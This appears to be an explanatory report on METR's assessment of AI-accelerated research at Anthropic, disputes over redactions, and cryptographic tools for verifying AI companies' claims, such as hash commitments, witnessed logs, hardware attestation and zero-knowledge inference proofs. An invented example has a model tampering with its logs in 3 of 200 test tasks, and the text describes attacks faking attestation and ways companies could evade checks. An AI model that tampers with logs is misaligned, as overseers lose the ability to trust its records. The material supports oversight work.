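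According to Mowshowitz, including the newest internal models raised the estimate from the 1.7 in the Haiku card to 1.9. These models also continued the steeper trend, which made a lasting change in pace more plausible. From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace.

Scheduled reports would have disclosed the later models long after METR did. Anthropic finished training Model 3 after the August report's cut-off, and under its own timetable the next risk report could come as late as February 2027. METR published its assessment a week after its work inside the company ended.

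But METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and did not ask to. It relied on the scores Anthropic gave it, so a mistake in those scores, or a decision to leave out a disappointing model, would have affected METR's estimate too.

### How much of the increase came from AI

Measuring the acceleration doesn't show what caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

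Some of the evidence came from interviews. One researcher said that trying an idea used to take a day or two of work, so staff skipped some experiments, but that with AI's help they now ran far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration.

Anthropic's staff also answered informal polls on Slack by reacting with emoji. In October, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

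Even if the staff were right about their own productivity, the company would not progress 12 times as fast. Suppose a project needs five days of coding and five days of waiting for a training run. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the project takes about 5.4 days instead of 10, so the team finishes it only 1.8 times as fast. Faster coding also doesn't guarantee that the experiment will produce anything useful.

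### Why the published figures can all be right

METR's estimate of 1.9 can be consistent with Anthropic's statements that AI had not doubled its pace. If the old rate is 1, the extra speed is 0.9. METR guesses that AI caused 80% of that acceleration, or 0.72. AI would therefore have raised the rate from 1 to about 1.7, which is less than double, and other causes would have added the remaining 0.18.

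This 1.7 matches the Haiku card's figure only by coincidence, because the Haiku figure includes every cause of faster growth. Applying the same 80% to the Haiku figure gives an AI speed-up of about 1.6, which is consistent with the Opus card's "at least 1.5".

The August report used a slightly different definition, comparing Anthropic's speed with what it would have been without AI. Without AI's 0.72, the October rate of 1.9 would have been 1.18, so AI made research about 1.6 times as fast. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the old rate already includes some help from AI before October 2025.

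These calculations show that the statements are compatible, but not that Anthropic was below its threshold. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, a total of 2.25 times the old rate would mean that AI alone had doubled the old rate, and 2.25 is well within METR's confidence interval. With the same 80% share, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.4 times the old one at the low end of that interval and 2.4 times at the high end. A different guess about AI's share would change these numbers.

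METR also said the total might be too high if Anthropic had an unusually slow period before late 2025, or if the index gives too much weight to tasks that are easy to check. It might be too low if some growth rates had recently increased further. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

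### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed by July

Differences in definition and timing can't fully explain the different answers, because Anthropic wrote two versions of the August report with the same cut-off, a public one and a private one that METR read. Brinsa compares them. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

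METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought calling this roughly two would have informed readers better than calling it less than two. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

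Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe 1.2 as well as 1.97, and the public version left out that Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible. Anyone deciding whether the company's strongest precautions were already due would have wanted to know that.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

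Both can be true because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before serious danger, to give the company time to prepare. The disagreement matters because crossing the threshold affects when Anthropic should have its extra security and monitoring in place, even if nothing harmful has happened.

METR had already identified a related weakness in its May review of the February report. It argued that Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

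Anthropic changed its public position within days of METR's two November publications. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through Anthropic's filings. In an earlier amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the Mythos 5.2 card of 9 November, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a second amendment, it said it had determined that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

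Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. Neither shows whether METR was right about July. If it was, 118 days passed between 15 July and Anthropic's public acknowledgement, which appeared in a document for investors nine days before the company's shares began trading.

### Conclusions, process and evidence

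METR's two publications were much more transparent about some things than others. Transparency about conclusions means outsiders learn what the assessors decided. Transparency about process means they learn how the assessors worked, including what the assessors could see and what the company removed. Transparency about evidence means outsiders get the data and reasoning, so they can judge for themselves whether the conclusions follow.

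| Kind of transparency | What METR could publish | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | The pace of progress has roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| Process | Dates, staffing, number of interviews, a conflict of interest, and a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss | The detailed description of the data that METR saw |
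| Evidence | The benchmark trend, and summaries of interviews and staff polls | Key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, a much broader right than it has over the work of METR's embedded team. METR gave the company a full report of about 100 pages and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help other AI developers go faster.

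In return, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This is useful because readers might otherwise have assumed that the published benchmark trend was METR's only evidence and judged its conclusions by that trend alone.

METR also disclosed details that Anthropic might have preferred to leave out, including that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the work, before METR had reached a conclusion, so the question remains open.

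One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers can use these facts to decide how much to trust METR, but they can't check its work.

The gap matters most for the estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. That estimate is needed to judge whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Readers can at least compare the 1.9 figure with the performance of models that Anthropic has released, but they have no similar way to check the 80% because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it.

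METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same documents might reach a different conclusion. For this reason, METR says the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes its case stronger, but given this uncertainty, it may not.

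There is some reason to trust that judgment. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually brings diminishing returns and depends on increases in computing power, but it changed its mind after seeing the data. This suggests that it didn't simply find what it expected, though its interpretation could still be wrong.

### Cotra's case for public evidence and McCandlish's defence of the redactions

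Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. She argues that outside investigators should therefore form hypotheses and gather evidence, as scientists do, and let other experts examine it.

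She expects three benefits. First, AI companies could learn from one another's safety work in enough detail to try it themselves. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share such details privately, so they mostly learn from public papers and reports. Second, scientists outside the companies, who gain less from faster development than company employees do, could join the debate about safety standards. Third, outsiders could tell careful evaluators from lenient ones, which they can't do if evaluators publish only a verdict.

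Cotra accepts that evaluators will sometimes have to protect trade secrets and can't publish everything. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code. She expects that readers will still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't want them to have to accept the evaluators' scientific judgment as well.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he conceded that they make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, so publishing them could increase the risk that METR was worried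 about.

McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and as a founder he has a large stake in the company. That stake gives him a financial reason to keep its methods secret, in addition to the safety reason, but it doesn't make the safety reason wrong. If Anthropic had found a cheap way to double its pace, a competitor could copy it from a public report within weeks, and nobody could take the information back.

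Cotra's point about companies learning from one another works best for safety methods, such as how to monitor AI agents. McCandlish is worried about companies learning how to make more capable models, which Cotra presumably wouldn't want either. Her other two points apply fully to this case, because outside scientists can't assess the 80% estimate or tell how well METR interpreted the evidence behind it.

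McCandlish's argument also justifies some redactions better than others. Details of a training method or a list of the bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome could help a competitor. A rough estimate of how much AI had contributed overall would reveal much less, and METR did publish one. Outsiders can't tell how much the removed passages would have helped a competitor, because even METR's descriptions of the redactions had to avoid sensitive information.

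Congress could obtain the unredacted report without making it public. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators would need technical experts to interpret the material, but they could at least have those experts check whether METR's conclusions followed from it.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress, including where it stood against its safety framework. The reaction to Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November showed that company statements can leave outsiders with the same problem. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

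techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Its author does believe that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the prospectus can't confirm the dates in the essay, and it gives outsiders no way to check whether Anthropic keeps to the 14 days.

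## Records and proofs that outsiders can check without trusting the company

In October, Anthropic could have published a short code computed from its training schedule, then released the schedule with Amodei's essay on 30 November. Anyone could have recomputed the code and confirmed that the November start date was already in the schedule in October. This would have settled part of what the essay's critics doubted by showing that the date wasn't invented for the essay, but it would not have proved that staff meant to follow the schedule.

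Researchers have worked for years on verifiable transparency of this kind. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and his co-authors examined how well AI developers could support their claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy, and how well others could assess those claims. They cautioned that verifiable claims are only part of trustworthy development, which also depends on laws and their enforcement.

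*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Andrew Trask and colleagues, describes structured transparency, the use of technical tools to give someone the answer to an agreed question without the data behind it. For example, a regulator might learn that a model failed 3 of 200 tests without receiving the model or the tests. The paper presents these tools as promising but incomplete.

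Some of those tools now work, mostly as prototypes. More than 100 researchers and engineers compared them in May at a meeting run by the non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. *AViD Workshop 2026*, the organisers' summary, reports that many approaches are not ready for large-scale use, but that recent advances are making stronger assurance technically feasible.

### Committing to a limit before the test

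The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a hash of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

In the invented case, the company could use a hash to fix its limit on log tampering before testing the model:

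1. It writes the rule: "No internal use if the model tampers with its logs in more than 1% of test tasks."
2. It adds a long random number to the rule and computes the hash of both together.
3. It publishes the hash on 1 February but keeps the rule and the number private.
4. It tests the model and finds tampering in 3 of 200 tasks, or 1.5%.
5. It publishes the rule and the number. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the one from 1 February.

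The random number keeps the rule secret until the last step. Without it, an outsider could guess the wording, try every limit from 0.1% to 10%, and see which one produced the published hash.

The company could still cheat by publishing two hashes, one for a limit of 1% and one for 2%, and later revealing only the limit that the model had met. To prevent this, it would have to publish all its commitments in one place and label each with the model it covers, so that outsiders could see any it never revealed. A hash also can't show that the company hadn't already run the tests in January. An outside evaluator could rule this out by keeping the test questions secret until the hash was public.

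### A log of eight approvals

A company could use hashes to protect a whole series of decisions. Suppose it writes a record each time someone approves a model for internal use, and the approver signs the record digitally. Only the holder of a secret key can produce that signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The company has eight records, R1 to R8, and R3 is the approval of 3 March.

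The company combines them in a Merkle tree, which IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) describes as a binary tree in which each node above the bottom row is a hash of its children. Writing H for the hash function:

- The bottom row holds one hash per record: h1 = H(R1), and so on up to h8 = H(R8).
- The next row combines them in pairs: h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6) and h78 = H(h7, h8).
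- The row above combines the pairs: h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h5678 = H(h56, h78).
- The root is H(h1234, h5678).

The company signs the root, the number of records and the date, and publishes all three. If the company later gives an evaluator a copy of R3, she can check that the log contains this exact record. She needs only three more hashes from the company: h4, h12 and h5678.

| Step | What she computes | What she uses |
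|---|---|---|
| 1 | h3 | Her copy of R3 |
| 2 | h34 | h3 and the supplied h4 |
| 3 | h1234 | The supplied h12 and h34 |
| 4 | The root | h1234 and the supplied h5678 |

If her root matches the published one, R3 is in the log. If someone had changed a word in R3, h3 would differ, and so would every hash above it. She learns nothing about the other seven records, provided each contains a random number like the one in the commitment. The proof stays small as the log grows. In a log of 1,048,576 records, she would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

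Outsiders can use the same tree to check whether the company has changed earlier records. Suppose it adds four records, R9 to R12, to the first eight. The new root is the hash of the old root and one other hash, which summarises the four new records. An outsider who kept the old root asks for that other hash and recomputes the new root. If the company had edited or removed any of the first eight records, the recomputed root would not match the company's new root.

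But the company could keep two logs, showing the regulator one in which R3 mentions the safety team's objection and the evaluator another in which it doesn't. Each log would pass every check described so far. The regulator and the evaluator could detect the deception by comparing roots. They would find two different roots for the same eight records, each with a company signature that the company could not plausibly deny.

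An outside witness can make this comparison routine. The witness, perhaps a university, keeps the last root it signed, and signs a new one only if the company proves that the new log extends the old one. The company can prove this without showing the witness any records. If readers accept only roots with the witness's signature, the company can't show different readers different logs unless the witness helps it.

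### The precedent of website certificates

Web browsers already rely on logs like this. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate from a company called a certificate authority, which vouches that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of false certificates. Somebody used some of them to intercept Iranian users' Gmail traffic, and DigiNotar was bankrupt by September.

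Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, says the system is meant to let anyone audit certificate authorities, notice suspect certificates and audit the logs themselves. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp that works as a receipt. According to the IETF's draft of the standard, anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and if the log fails to provide it, that is evidence that the log is not working correctly.

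The system works partly because website owners have a reason to check the logs. A bank that finds a certificate it never requested knows at once that something is wrong. It also works because browsers enforce it. Chrome and Safari have rejected new certificates without log timestamps since 2018, so unlogged certificates are nearly useless.

Some people would have a similar reason to check a log of approvals at an AI company. The head of the safety team, for example, would notice if her objection was missing. But nothing would enforce logging as the browser does, since employees can use a model whether or not anyone has logged its approval. The company could set up its servers to refuse any model without a logged approval, but outsiders would then need to know that the servers worked that way.

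Governments could also require such records. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists rules that countries might agree on. Under one, developers would give at least one independent body a cryptographic commitment to every checkpoint and its training data, without revealing either. Another would require approval before any deployment, including internal use.

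### Signatures from a protected processor

Hardware attestation could let outsiders check what code a company's servers are running. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside a processor. When a protected program starts, the processor computes a hash of its code. An outsider sends a new random number, which stops the company from reusing an old signature, and the processor signs the number and the hash together. The outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of code she has inspected.

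*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses such hardware for safety tests. The developer's weights and the auditor's questions go into the protected part of the machine, which runs the test, and neither party sees the other's data. Hiding the questions makes it harder for the developer to train a model on them. The attestation proves that the agreed test produced the score, but the score is still misleading if the test is bad.

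*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to guardrails, programs that screen an AI agent's behaviour. The system it describes proves that a particular open-source guardrail ran before the agent replied. The proof doesn't show that the reply is safe, because a guardrail can run as designed and still miss something dangerous.

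Attestation is fast, and companies have their own reasons to adopt it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents related tools as a way to protect the company's model weights and its users' data. But outsiders have to trust that the manufacturer designed the processor properly and kept its keys safe. Current systems also work poorly with the most powerful models, whose weights can take up several terabytes of memory.

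Physical security is a harder problem because the company under scrutiny often controls the building. In an attack called BadRAM, published in 2024, researchers used about $10 of equipment to make a memory module misreport its size, which let them bypass protections in AMD's server processors and fake an attestation. AMD released a fix, but other physical attacks remain possible. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's stated protections for its H100 chip don't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Tamper-evident enclosures would help if someone other than the company inspected them.

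### Proving a calculation without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The guarantee comes from mathematics, so an outsider doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. An AI company could use such proofs to show which model produced a reply.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a case in which Anthropic invisibly interfered with how its Fable model handled some requests about developing frontier AI. After public criticism, Anthropic switched to visibly passing such requests to Opus 4.8. A customer with a proof for each reply could detect a secret change of model. She could also detect hidden instructions added to her request if she checked the proof against exactly what she had sent.

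Running a language model mostly involves multiplying and adding, so a proof has to show that enormous sums are correct. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that most systems that can handle large models use a method called sumcheck. As a small example, let g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four possible values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, and the company claims that they add up to 11.

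1. The company adds the two cases for y and sends the resulting formula, 5x + 3. The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 4, which gives 5 × 4 + 3 = 23. The company must now show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 23.
3. The company sends g(4, y) = 8 + 7y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 8 and 15, which add up to 23.
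4. The checker picks 10 for y, which gives 78. She works out g(4, 10) = 8 + 30 + 40 = 78 and accepts the claim.

If the company claimed a total of 12, it would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 6x + 3. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the checker's random number would almost certainly give a different value on the false line than on the true one. The company would then have to defend another false total in the next round, and the last step would expose it. Real proofs draw the random numbers from such a large range that a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

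Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a billion terms need only about 30 rounds. In a real proof, the checker can't do the last step because she doesn't have the weights. Instead, the company gives her one value derived from the weights, with evidence that it matches a commitment published earlier. Extra random numbers disguise the values so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

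The company has much more work to do than the checker. It must account for every intermediate value, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips handle badly. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of light fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion parameters allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on one 80-gigabyte chip only because the software works through the model one layer at a time.

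### What FlashProve proves and what it costs

On 2 November, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The provider publishes a commitment to a model's weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these figures for a single H100 chip:

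- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.
- The software proves about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes.
- Checking that proof takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, with no graphics chip.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing of the same text, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

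Few companies would spend that much GPU time proving every reply, but they could prove a random sample. If proving a reply takes 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the total. Suppose a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies. An outsider who demanded proofs for 500 randomly chosen replies would have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of detecting the substitution. The provider would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones had been chosen.

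FlashProve can't yet do this for a commercial service. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights.

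The proof also covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always chooses its next token by a fixed rule. Commercial services usually use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can change a reply, and often choose tokens partly at random. Anthropic compared 192 replies from floating-point inference with the whole-number version's top choices. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none matched at every position. The provider had not swapped models, so an exact check would have raised 192 false alarms. A looser check can accept such replies, but it doesn't establish how the provider generated them.

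Customers must also know which model the commitment belongs to. A dishonest provider could publish the commitment of a cheap model under the name of an expensive one, and every proof would still be valid. Ticong therefore advises getting the commitment from an independent party. An embedded evaluator could be that party. If it published the commitment of the model it tested, customers could confirm that the evaluator's findings apply to the model they use.

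Outsiders who check a proof also have to trust the checking software. Anthropic used Lean, a system for writing computer-verifiable proofs, to prove that a slow version of the checking program is secure. The fast version has no such guarantee, though the two versions agreed on every test proof. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that its paper, Lean proofs and working code all describe the same system.

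UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use FlashProve. Clubic's *Anthropic développe un système pour prouver l’identité des modèles d’IA* quotes Anthropic, in French, calling the work intermediate progress and inviting others to examine and improve it.

### How it compares with other systems

Proofs were far slower a year earlier. *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply with an older system, zkLLM, would take about 18 days. The estimate assumed a separate proof for every new token, whereas newer systems prove a whole sequence at once.

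| System | Model tested | Reported speed | Who can check the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | About 2.6 tokens per second for one pass over a text | Anyone with the hardware; the code is public |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Up to 2.9 tokens per second, without a graphics chip | Reviewers and readers of an academic paper |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second | Nobody outside the company; it has not published its code |
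| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens per second | Anyone with the hardware; the code is public |

The DeepProve figure comes from *DeepProve* (2026), by Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Lagrange Labs. Xia and colleagues, at Shenzhen University, list the first three systems in a wider comparison that doesn't include FlashProve. They warn that the speeds are not directly comparable, because developers measured the systems on different hardware, with different models and levels of security.

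They also measured six proof systems themselves and found that no single operation accounts for most of the computing time. The slowest operation changes with the system and the length of the text. A chip that speeds up one operation tenfold may therefore make the whole proof only slightly faster. Only three of the 20 representative hardware designs they reviewed had been tried on machine learning, and none on a language model.

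Checks that need less computation offer weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, where zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove inference with the same model. The customer examines only a sample of the calculation, so she might miss a fraud, and the provider has to reveal some of the model's weights. In *DiFR*, someone runs the model again and checks whether any differences are small enough to come from rounding. That person needs the weights, so the public would have to trust whoever the company gave them to.

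### Proofs about training and computing power

Proving how a company trained a model is much harder than proving how the model produced one reply. In the comparison by Xia and colleagues, one system took two to four minutes to prove a single step of light fine-tuning, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Training a frontier model takes a great many steps, each much larger than this one.

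*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this burden by proving only the outcome of training. An auditor chooses some inputs, and the developer proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on them. This took about two minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, regardless of how long it had been trained. But the proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model, so a stolen copy would also pass.

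*ZKPROV* (2025) describes a method meant to prove which dataset a model was trained on without revealing the dataset or the model. Such a proof could support a developer's claim that it used a licensed collection of books. To show that it used no pirated books, the developer would also have to account for everything else that went into training.

Researchers are also trying to prove how much computing power a training run used, which matters because the California and New York laws apply only above 10²⁶ operations. Some want to do this with zero-knowledge proofs. Others want to place sensors in data centres to measure power use, which would roughly show what the chips were doing but reveal few trade secrets. A sensor might detect a training run the company had left out of its records, but not what the model was learning.

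| Tool | Exact claim proved | Cost | Trust that remains | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | This text existed when the hash came out | Almost nothing | A reliable date for the hash | Ready |
| Log with a witness | This record is in the log, and nobody has rewritten earlier ones | Low | An honest witness | Proven for website certificates |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine processor loaded this code | Little extra computing | The manufacturer, the code and the building's security | Available, but hard to use for the largest models |
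| Zero-knowledge proof of a reply | These weights give this reply under a fixed set of rules | 72 to 94 times the GPU time, for FlashProve | The checking software and the source of the commitment | Prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a training outcome | This model reaches this score on the auditor's inputs | About two minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model | The auditor's choice of inputs | Research |
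| Power sensors | Chips at this site drew power in a certain pattern | Installing and guarding the sensors | The sensors, and the absence of other sites | Early research |

### Integrity, truth and completeness

A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since. It is true if it was accurate when it was made. A set of records is complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. Hashes and logs protect integrity very well, but they don't stop a company from logging a false record.

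If an executive signs a false statement that he considered the safety team's objection, logging the statement prevents him from changing his account later. The log doesn't expose the lie, but it would help an investigator who found other evidence.

Zero-knowledge proofs can establish that a calculation gives a certain result, but that result may still be misleading. If a model says that a dangerous chemical is safe to drink, FlashProve can prove that the model wrote this, even though it is false.

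Completeness is usually the hardest property to prove. Outsiders can use a log to detect that a record was removed, but not that a decision was never entered. A company can get closest to completeness when a machine creates the record at a step nobody can skip. For example, if its servers loaded only models with a logged approval, and attestation showed that they enforced this rule, outsiders would know that every model on those servers had a logged approval. They still wouldn't know about models on servers outside the system, though power sensors might reveal that such servers existed.

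### Which facts about a company fit in a log

Formal acts are well suited to logging because someone already performs them at a definite moment. A company could log board votes, declarations of shareholdings, and each model approval, including who gave it, when, under which version of the company's safety framework, and whether anyone had objected in writing. It could keep these records private and prove only a total, such as the number of approvals given in the past year despite a written objection.

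A log could also protect people who object. The head of the safety team could submit her memo and receive a signed timestamp, as a certificate authority does. If the company later left the memo out of the log, she could demand proof that it was there, and the company's failure to provide it would support her account. She would need to be able to submit the memo without her manager's permission, and to keep the timestamp if she left the company. A hash of the memo would be enough, so she wouldn't have to reveal its contents.

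A log does not capture informal pressure. Suppose a reviewer has objected, and an executive stops her in a corridor to say that a month's delay would ruin the fundraising and that people will remember who caused it. She withdraws her objection and signs the approval. The log shows two valid signatures and no dispute, and every hash is correct.

The executive can also sign a statement that he has no conflict of interest, and the log will preserve it whether or not it is true. Outsiders could catch some lies by comparing the statement with the company's share register, if the company had also committed to the register. But the register wouldn't include shares held by his brother, a job that a supplier had promised him, or a bonus agreed by word of mouth.

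Logging could even lead companies to make more decisions in conversation instead of in writing. An executive who knows that outsiders may one day read every written objection has a reason to ask staff to raise concerns in person. An evaluator who can speak privately with the safety team might still hear those concerns, but someone who checked only the log would see fewer objections and might conclude that the company had become safer.
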